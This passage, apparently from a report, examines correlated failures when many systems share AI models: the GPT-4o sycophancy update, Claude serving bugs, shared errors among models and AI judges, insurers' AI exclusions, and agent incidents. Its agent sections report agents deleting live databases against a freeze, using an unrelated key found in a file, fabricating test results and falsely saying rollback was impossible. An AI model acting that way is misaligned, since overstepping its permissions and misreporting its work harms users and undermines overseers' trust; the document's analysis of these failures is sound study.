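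Insurers are much less alarmed by failures. CyberCube expected that insured losses from the Microsoft outage would probably fall near the bottom of its range, and Marsh Re called the effect on the insurance market "minimal", as Howard reported. Both are probably right about insurers, but insurers' losses are a poor measure of the cost to everyone else. If Anderson's $7 billion figure is roughly correct, CyberCube's estimate implies that insurers will pay less than 1.5% of it. Many policies cover attacks more fully than failures, so comparing insured losses makes failures look less serious than they are.

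Guy Carpenter estimated that ransomware striking a widely used operating system could cause $600 million to $2 billion in insurable losses, twice its range of $300 million to $1 billion for the accidental CrowdStrike outage. The firm wrote that the effect of a malicious event would be "far greater", which is a strong description given that the two ranges overlap. But an attack would bring costs that an accident mostly lacks, such as ransom payments, restoring data, and hiring investigators and specialist lawyers.

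The same firm's list of five mid-sized events also supports the view that attacks are the bigger problem for insurers. Four were attacks: those on Change Healthcare and CDK Global, and the thefts of data through the file-transfer program MOVEit and from customers of the data company Snowflake. The fifth, the CrowdStrike outage, was an accident.

Counts of outages miss most thefts of this kind. Of the 188 telecom incidents, 178 were service outages, but a thief can copy a customer database without causing one. Outage counts also miss fraud against individuals. In a survey cited by CBS News, 17% of American consumers said they had lost money to a digital security breach. If we include theft, fraud and extortion, attacks probably still cost more in total than accidental failures, although none of these estimates gives the total cost of either.

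For outages alone, however, accidental failures in European telecoms and finance are far more common than attacks. The worst of these failures cost about as much as all but the worst attacks.

The worst possible attack would probably still do more damage than the worst accident. CrowdStrike's customers could repair their computers by deleting one file. An attacker who controlled the same update channel could have erased the disks instead, and each owner would then have needed a good backup to recover.

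## When many systems run on the same AI model

A company that builds a product on a large AI model usually has no copy of the model, so it can't fix a fault by deleting a file, as CrowdStrike's customers could. Its software sends text over the internet to the developer's servers, which run the model and return an answer. A bank's chatbot, a hospital's note-taking program and a programmer's assistant may all use the same model, so a change to it can reach all of them on the same day without anyone installing anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that relying on a few models in this way creates single points of failure across healthcare, finance and education.

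Customers often cannot tell that anything has changed. A developer may retrain a model and keep its name. Even a fixed version number identifies only the model itself, the very large set of numbers that training produces. The answers also depend on the servers that run the model, the program that picks each word, and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before every conversation. A developer can change any of these and keep the same version number, much as CrowdStrike changed its pattern files without changing its sensor.

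### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what would please them even when honest advice would have served them better. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

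OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several scoring systems rate them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The April update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

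Invented numbers show how that can happen:

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main score | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| User rating | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total if user ratings count for 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Total if user ratings count for 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training favours the candid answer with the first weighting and the flattering one with the second, although neither answer has changed.

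The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding and conversation. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users had reacted well, a decision it later described as the wrong call.

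The A/B test was weak evidence because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause the problem. A flattering model will do well in any test based on whether people liked its answers.

OpenAI monitored use of the new version for two days and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This was much faster than repairing the machines in the CrowdStrike outage because the model ran on servers that OpenAI controlled. But a rollback cannot undo decisions people have already made on bad advice, and OpenAI did not estimate how many people had made such decisions. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, compared OpenAI's account to a good report on an outage, except that the incident was "an AI personality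 bug". The comparison is fair, although users notice an outage at once, whereas they may mistake flattery for good advice.

### Three bugs in Claude

A few months later, Claude models had problems that were harder to find. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces them to three bugs in the systems that run the models, rather than to any change in the models themselves.

The first bug sent some ordinary requests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for very long requests, which made the answers worse. It began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of the model's requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had trouble repeatedly while others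 had none. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one misrouted message.

Anthropic introduced two more bugs on 25 and 26 August and did not report what share of all requests either one affected. One was a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into program code. The other involved how Claude chooses words. Claude writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from the most probable candidates, and a shortcut for finding those candidates sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround that engineers had added for a different problem in December 2024 hid this defect. They removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause.

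Anthropic tests changes with benchmarks and spot checks, and it releases them to small groups first. It admitted that these evaluations had missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. It also admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy tests.

Suppose a model answers 80% of test questions correctly, but only 60% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the overall score falls to 79.84%. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance typically moves the score by about 1.3 points, so nobody would notice the drop. Engineers would need about 250,000 questions to reduce that variation to half the size of the drop. If 16% of requests went to the wrong server, the score would fall by 3.2 points, and engineers would probably see a hint of the problem with 1,000 questions. Either test could reveal the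 problem only if its questions passed through the faulty routing. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. As the complaints grew more frequent and persistent, the company opened an investigation in late August that uncovered the three bugs. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them to the load-balancing change, which looked routine. Each bug produced different symptoms at different rates, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which protects users but makes faults harder to reproduce.

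Specific examples from users helped engineers isolate the causes. For instance, after removing the token-selection bug from Claude Haiku 3.5, the engineers noticed that complaints about another model, Opus 3, matched the same bug, and they removed it there too. Anthropic declared the incident resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared, according to its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025).

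Although many customers shared the same model, the failures had little effect on those who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and neither of the other two bugs affected these services. A company that used Claude through Amazon would probably have noticed nothing. Flaws in the systems around a model may affect only one company's platform, unlike a flaw in the model itself, which reaches everyone who uses that version.

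### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic had a similar problem the next year. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its programming agent worse in March and April 2026:

- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning that Claude does before it answers, because long pauses made the program seem frozen. It told users about the change and let them reverse it, but most kept the new default. After complaints, Anthropic restored the old one on 7 April.
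- On 26 March, it released a change that was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program went on clearing it at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and usually 100 words in a final answer. The quality of its programming fell, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days later.

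The reasoning bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the word limit. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop.

All three changes were in the software around the models, so customers who sent requests directly to the models were unaffected. Fortune (2026) reported that some Claude Code users had cancelled their subscriptions and that users felt Anthropic had dismissed their complaints. It also reported that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic credited users who had sent specific, reproducible examples with making the repairs possible.

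### Different models, the same mistakes

A company can protect itself against one supplier's bad update by using models from several suppliers. OpenAI's sycophantic update, for example, did not affect Claude. Using several suppliers protects less well against wrong answers, because models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They used public test results from the AI company Hugging Face, covering 349 models and 12,032 questions, and from Stanford University's HELM, covering 71 models and 14,042 questions.

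| | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers somewhat more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Random choice is a low standard of comparison because some wrong answers are especially tempting. Two strangers who both get the capital of Australia wrong will probably both say Sydney. Kim and colleagues accept that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this. For each pair of 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were, and then measured how much more the pair's failures overlapped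 than this estimate predicted. Some excess overlap remained, so tempting answers do not fully explain the shared failures. Whatever the cause, a company that trusts an answer because two models agree on it will be misled when both make the same mistake.

Later studies found shared errors in other kinds of work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models to make rough numerical estimates. Their errors had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 when measured with methods that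 give less weight to extreme cases.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists likely reasons, including similar designs and training methods, and overlapping training data such as Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. These similarities would explain why changing supplier helps so little. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studied AI agents in financial markets and found that two strong models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak models from the same company.

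Tieman and Markou offer a more useful guide than the supplier's name to which models are likely to fail together. They measured the similarity of two models by compressing their answers to open-ended questions together, since texts with common patterns take up less space that way. On separate tests, the least similar fifth of pairs had about half as much overlap in failures beyond chance as the most similar fifth. The overall relationship was modest, however, and even the least similar pairs failed together more often than by chance.

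### Who is harmed when everyone uses the same model

Shared errors harm only some people. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which AI models screened applicants and each firm interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but an applicant the models misjudged would have had few other chances.

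The result changed when each firm could hire only one person. Firms then filled about the same number of jobs whichever models they used. With a single shared model, successful applicants tended to have several offers to choose from, so on average they got jobs they liked better. The firms did worst with one shared model and best when each used the latest model from a different company. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but accuracy helped the firms more than variety did.

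In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) also doubt that using one algorithm everywhere makes it more likely that some people will be shut out of every opportunity. They warn against relying on a quick analogy with farming, where planting a single crop raises the risk of losing the whole harvest. The simulation supports their caution for hiring, where one applicant's loss is often another's gain. The simulation is less reassuring about cases where the same wrong advice reaches many people, because nobody gains from it.

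### One model checking another

AI models produce far more text and code than people can read, so developers increasingly use one model to check another. How well this works depends on how many mistakes the two models share. Suppose a model writes 500 wrong answers. If the checker misses one in ten at random, 50 will get through. But if the checker shares half of the writer's mistakes and accepts all of those, 250 will get through, plus a tenth of the other 250, for a total of 275.

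Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether models give higher marks to models that resemble them. Nine models judged answers from 39 models to questions from a set of 8,707. The judges had no answer key, so they had to rely on their own knowledge. The researchers measured how alike two models were with this formula:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

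For example, if two unrelated models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, they will agree on about 65.3% of the questions, mostly because both are right. If they instead agree on 80%, their similarity is about 0.42.

Models acting as judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this effect was deserved, because accurate models resemble each other. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% against 41%.

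In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. If that continues, AI checkers will become less independent just as people come to rely on them more. The researchers could not prove that similarity causes the higher marks, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without changing its abilities.

Adding more judges helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is unrelated to another. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of c, the panel is worth about this many independent votes:

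k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are worth only 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% in a simulation of independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the questions. The "right" answers were the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used other tests and found a similar effect, with ten AI judges worth only about 3.5 independent ones.

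In the Colombian law study, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, because the models with the right answer were often in the minority. Sometimes no model is right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17, so no method of choosing among their answers could have been right on more than about 95%. Calculations based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted only about half as many problems that every model would fail. Seventeen problems are too few to establish the exact rate, but companies that measure only pairs may underestimate how often every model will be wrong.

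A different model can still be a useful reviewer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. A cheaper model from another company did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. This small, single-author study is the most direct evidence here on finding planted mistakes.

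Anthropic's test of its reasoning bug also suggests that a reviewer's ability matters. When the company gave two of its models the faulty change and the related code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered only one bug, and Anthropic already knew which change contained it, so the test is weak evidence of how often either model would find such bugs in everyday use.

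Disagreement between models is still informative, because at least one must be wrong if the question has a single right answer. Agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if the models made mistakes independently. A check that doesn't depend on a model's judgement, such as running the program or looking up the cited law, can catch mistakes that all the models share.

### Insurers' response

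In late 2025 the insurers AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*. WR Berkley's proposed wording, quoted in the newsletter aicentral's *The coverage gap*, would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to add standard AI exclusions to general liability policies, which cover businesses when other people sue them. The broadest, form CG 40 47, excludes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation arising from generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Form CG 40 48 leaves physical harm covered. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* calls these changes the end of "silent AI", a counterpart to silent cyber in which older policies covered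 AI losses because they did not mention AI.

Insurers' main fear is having to cover many related losses at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could handle a single loss of $400 million but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*. The insurer Chubb warns in its guide for risk managers that AI can repeat an error across many transactions and that losses may become more correlated.

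Each case that insurers cite concerns the liability of only one company. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, sued Google for at least $110 million over false statements in an AI-generated search summary. A court made Air Canada honour a discount that its chatbot had invented. The GPT-4o update and the Claude bugs come closer to what Kalinich described, because one supplier's change affected many users at once. But the harm from a poor answer depends on what each user did with it, and each claimant would have to prove a loss. Claims would therefore probably be fewer than the bad answers that led to them, and would arrive more slowly.

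The total also depends on the size of each claim. Ten thousand claims averaging $400,000 would total $4 billion, not far above Parametrix's upper estimate of $3 billion for the insured loss from the CrowdStrike outage. At an average of $10 million, they would total $100 billion, more than six times what insurers collected in cyber premiums. The fear is plausible but unproven, because no published study seems to have tested which average is more realistic.

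Insurers are divided. AIG told regulators that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions, which it described as an option for the future. In September 2026, most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh earns money by arranging cover, so it has an interest in keeping AI insurable. The market nevertheless seems to be moving towards exclusion. Insurers' interest in exclusions was growing in July, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). By November, exclusions were spreading through both general and professional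 liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

Some insurers sell separate AI cover, but the amounts are small. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that Congress prepare in stages a government backstop modelled on the American system for nuclear accidents. The backstop would cover only catastrophic, correlated AI losses that private insurers could not absorb. Preparing it in stages seems sensible, because a full guarantee now would commit public money to a risk nobody has yet measured.

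## AI agents with authority to act

Google's search summary and Air Canada's chatbot could only produce text, which caused harm when people relied on it. An AI agent uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, so it can act on its own mistakes. It may edit a program, change a database or place an order, often without anyone approving each step.

### What agents add to older automation

An ordinary automated system can do only what its programmers built it to do. Boeing's MCAS could move one surface on the tail, and Knight's router could send orders. A programming agent usually has the permissions of the person who started it, so it can run almost any command that person could. People grant this access because they don't know in advance what a task will require. The loss per action in the Knight Capital loss rule can therefore be as large as the damage from the worst single command the agent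 can run.

People give AI agents tasks and prohibitions in ordinary language. An agent told to "delete the old test data" has to work out which data are old and which are for testing. Telling an agent to "change nothing until Monday" makes a change less likely but doesn't prevent one.

Many customers also run copies of the same model. Suppose a model makes a destructive mistake in one task out of 100,000. A company that gives it 50 tasks every working day would expect one such mistake about every eight years, and would reasonably come to trust it. If customers worldwide give the model a million tasks a day, it will make about ten of these mistakes daily. The mistakes may cluster, because copies of one model tend to misread the same confusing situation in the same way, and even different models share many errors.

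Finally, the agent usually reports on its own work. Suppose it completes 90 of 100 tasks, and reports success on those 90 and on five of the ten it failed. The user receives 95 reports of success, five of them false, and will find none of those five by investigating only the reported failures.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in business software, had been working with an agent from the software company Replit for nine days when it deleted his live database. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything.

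The freeze was evidently only an instruction, since the agent could still run commands that changed live data. According to an interview with Replit's chief executive quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Lemkin had built both the app and its database on Replit. One agent could therefore reach both.

It is hard to establish what the agent took to be true when it ran the command. SFist (2025) reported that, in screenshots Lemkin posted, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence, because a language model generates an explanation as it does any other answer, by producing text that fits the conversation, and a person might write "I panicked" after such a mistake.

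Lemkin discovered the deletion himself, but the agent's reports made it harder to deal with. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, the agent also fabricated test results and data, and wrongly claimed that a rollback was impossible. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin tried it anyway and got his data back, according to the software engineer Vanlightly. If he had believed the agent, he might have treated the loss as permanent.

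### PocketOS, April 2026

A deletion at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, is better documented. Both the customer and its hosting company, Railway, published accounts, and the two print the same command. PocketOS's founder describes the events in Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On 24 April 2026 he had an agent working in the company's staging environment, a separate installation for testing. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By his account:

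1. The agent came across login details that did not match, and set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at Railway.
2. It searched for a key that would authorise the deletion and found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task.
3. PocketOS had created that key to add and remove web addresses. Railway's keys were not limited to one purpose, so it also worked for deleting disks. Crane says he had no idea.
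4. The agent sent one command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The disk held the live database and its backups.

The deletion took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had not checked this or read Railway's documentation. It also listed the rules it had broken, including one against running irreversible commands the user had not requested. This explanation is more credible than "I panicked" because it fits the recorded events, but the agent wrote it only after the deletion.

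Crane noticed quickly and alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. His customers, the rental firms, found out on Saturday morning, when people arrived to collect cars and the firms had no record of them. The most recent backup Crane could restore was three months old. He spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of the newest customers were still being charged for accounts that no longer existed.

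Abdelwahab wrote on Railway's blog that the company later recovered the whole database, so the lasting damage was much smaller than Crane had feared when he published his account. Abdelwahab added that the agent had bypassed existing safeguards by using an old interface. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, but a deletion ordered by a program took effect immediately. A week after the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour window to those deletions too (Railway, 2026).

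Another customer had lost a disk because of the same gap on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that such deletions were immediate and permanent. The thread does not show whether an agent or a person sent the delete command.

There have been similar reports since. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that wiped a finished season from a production server. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases of damage by agents with no attacker involved. Cyera sells protection against such damage, and its count can't be turned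 into a failure rate without knowing how many tasks agents completed safely.

### Amazon's disputed cases

An AWS service was interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. The Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, linked the interruption to Kiro, Amazon's programming agent. One of them said engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention", according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The agent reportedly chose to delete the system it was working on and rebuild it, according to The Decoder.

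Employees told the newspaper that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them. According to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, the engineers also did not require a second person's approval, which would normally have been necessary.

Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, meaning that someone had set access permissions wrongly. It said that any other tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem, and it told Reuters that the involvement of AI tools was "a coincidence". The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it.

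The two accounts are compatible on the main point. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected. This explains how the agent was able to delete the system, but not why it did. Neither account covers what the agent had assumed or who first noticed the deletion. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that it saw the lack of a second approval as part of the problem.

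Amazon's shopping website then had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour outage that stopped customers from paying. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that internal documents described a "trend of incidents" linked to AI-assisted changes. Amazon replied that only one incident had involved AI tools, and that faulty AI-written code had not caused it. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in that incident an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had taken from an old internal wiki.

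This describes a common weakness, though Amazon may have intended it as a defence. The agent did not need permission to change the website, because an authorised person made the change for it. Requiring a person's approval helps only if that person can tell good advice from bad, which is difficult because fluent advice looks much the same whether it is based on an outdated page or a current one.

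### The drinks maker

People usually notice a deleted database within hours, but a system that keeps placing plausible orders can run undetected for much longer. CNBC reported in March 2026 that a drinks manufacturer's AI system did not recognise the company's own products after a change to holiday labels. According to the summary in *Silent AI Failures Are the Risk Your Business Can't See* (Bowling, 2026), the system treated the unfamiliar packaging as an error and ordered hundreds of thousands of extra cans to be produced. It could evidently start production without approval, and nobody noticed until the warehouse was full.

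The story illustrates this kind of failure well, but it is poor evidence of how common such failures are because the summary doesn't name the company. The mistake may not require an agent in the modern sense. A camera that recognises labels, connected to a fixed reordering rule, would make the same mistake, just as a thermostat overheats a room when its sensor is cold.

In May 2026, Fortune reported that Starbucks had dropped an AI system for counting milk, syrups and other supplies after nine months, following reports of inaccuracies (Rogelberg, 2026). Such counting errors are comparatively easy to catch, because an employee can check the number on the screen against the shelf.

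### Twenty-two silent failures in one assistant

The most detailed record of agents failing unnoticed covers a single personal assistant. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) analyses 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026, or one every two and a half days, in a system that Wu built and runs himself. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as collecting news and writing evening digests, and sends the results to its owner by WhatsApp and Discord. In each incident, something had failed while every automated check still passed.

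| Type of failure | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The computer behaved differently from the one used for development | 1, plus six smaller events | A monitoring program stopped on malformed text and stayed off for seven days |
| The design rested on a wrong assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three places, all wrong, and ran without it for five days |
| An error message disappeared or lost its meaning | 5 | Three programs in turn shortened a message until the cause was gone |
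| The system turned an error into invented content | 4 | A model wrote an industry analysis based on error messages |
| Someone missed a step, or a diagnostic tool could not see the problem | 8 | A new daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

The invented industry analysis began with one malformed character in a web page. The character cut short a request to the language model, which returned an error. A logging mistake then saved the error message where the next program expected findings from the assistant's stored notes. The model at the next stage was instructed to find connections in a list of error messages, and it wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened. The assistant sent this to Wu as a routine digest. He calls such a failure "fail-plausible" because the user receives a believable false report instead of an error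 or silence.

In another incident, an agent finished a task and wrote a note about it in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The agent had permission to write files and treated this one as an ordinary notebook. But the surrounding software treated any text in a file with that name as an instruction for the model to answer every message with a short code meaning that nothing needed attention. Another program removed the code before delivery, so the user received no replies for 13 hours, although every part of the system worked as designed.

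The silent failures that Wu recorded lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In the longest, copies to a backup disk failed because macOS had denied access. The tools for investigating the problem had also been denied access, so they returned empty results, which looked the same as finding nothing wrong.

Wu had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks, but a person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the silent failures. He also examined 15 incidents and found that the checks he had beforehand could not have prevented any of them, though they might have given some warning of two. The checks he added afterwards would block 13 of the 15 from recurring.

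The result of zero out of 15 is less striking than it sounds, because the study included only failures that reached live use while the automated indicators stayed green. This excluded any failure the checks had prevented. Wu acknowledges this problem for his software tests, and it also applies to the other checks. The finding that people noticed most of the failures is more informative, although Wu suspects he is an unusually attentive user.

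He also notes that the study covers one system on one computer for eight weeks, and that no independent reviewer classified the incidents. Claude helped to build the assistant, write the incident reports and draft the paper. The study omits failures that were still silent when it ended, so the true delays may be longer. His figures therefore can't be used to estimate how often other agents fail.

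The 22 cases suggest that most silent failures in an agent system are of familiar kinds. Only four involved invented content, and in one of those an ordinary program presented leftover headings as a weekly review when the language model was unavailable. The other 18 include errors that could also occur in a payroll system.

Other studies cover more systems in less depth. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) found 170 silent failures in 1,030 runs, or about one in six, across seven agent frameworks. All the tasks concerned computer security, so the rate may differ for other work. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites research by Pandey in which no standard measure detected more than two of seven ways that agents failed in live use. In one case, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while the variety of the agent's answers fell by a factor of 6.5.

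### AI and the outages of November 2026

Many people suspected AI was involved in the November outages, while others suspected hackers. During Microsoft's outage, its executive Lamanna said the cause was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", according to ABP Live's *Microsoft Says Network Upgrade Glitch Caused Outlook, Teams Outage*. Lamanna is responsible for Microsoft's AI agents, so he had an interest in denying that AI was involved. But Microsoft's later report also ruled out the use of AI tools, as El Cronista noted, and the defect it describes is enough to explain the outage. It is less clear whether the report rules out AI in writing the July fix as well as in running the servers.

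The flood of connection attempts behind the FAA's ground stop came from network equipment at two sites, which produced 1,000 attempts every four to five seconds, MeriTalk reported. People had a more specific reason to suspect AI here, because three days before the ground stop the agency had extended an AI planning system called SMART to all 22 of its en-route regions, according to Bot Mutiny's *The FAA Grounded Every US Flight Days After Expanding an AI Tool* (2026), which cites Scientific American. SMART takes in about 200 streams of data, including weather and staffing, and recommends schedules.

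The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, saw no sign of AI-related problems (Berger and Rose, 2026, *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*). By early December, he was blaming contractor errors and network glitches (The Irish Times, 2026, *Contractor errors and network glitches led to US air travel outage*). The timing of SMART's expansion was therefore probably a coincidence. That week's two largest outages are evidence that software can fail on this scale without an AI agent, and they should not count as evidence against agents.

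### Permissions or judgement

Some engineers argue that even the cases involving agents are really tool failures. Madden, of the database company Prisma, makes this argument in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026). It suits Prisma's business, since the company sells database tools, but there is a good deal of truth in it. If PocketOS's key had worked only for web addresses, or if Railway had kept the backups elsewhere, the agent's wrong guess would have done little harm. Companies can also correct permissions today, while nobody knows how to make a model that never guesses wrong.

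Excessive permissions are more dangerous when a system searches for ways to finish its task. PocketOS's key had sat unused in a file until an agent with a different task went looking for one. A fixed program for testing the staging environment would have stopped at the mismatched login and reported an error, and most human programmers would probably have asked a colleague.

Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Even if the error rate per task is no higher, companies use agents partly to get more tasks done, so the total number of mistakes can still rise.

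These incidents have so far been mostly separate. Lemkin's database, Amazon's cost tool and the drinks maker's warehouse each belonged to a single organisation. PocketOS's customers lost their bookings together because they shared a supplier, not because they all ran the same model. None of these cases was a correlated failure of agents, which would require something like a faulty model update that made thousands of them take the same harmful action on the same day. Shared models make such a failure possible.

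### Between failure and attack

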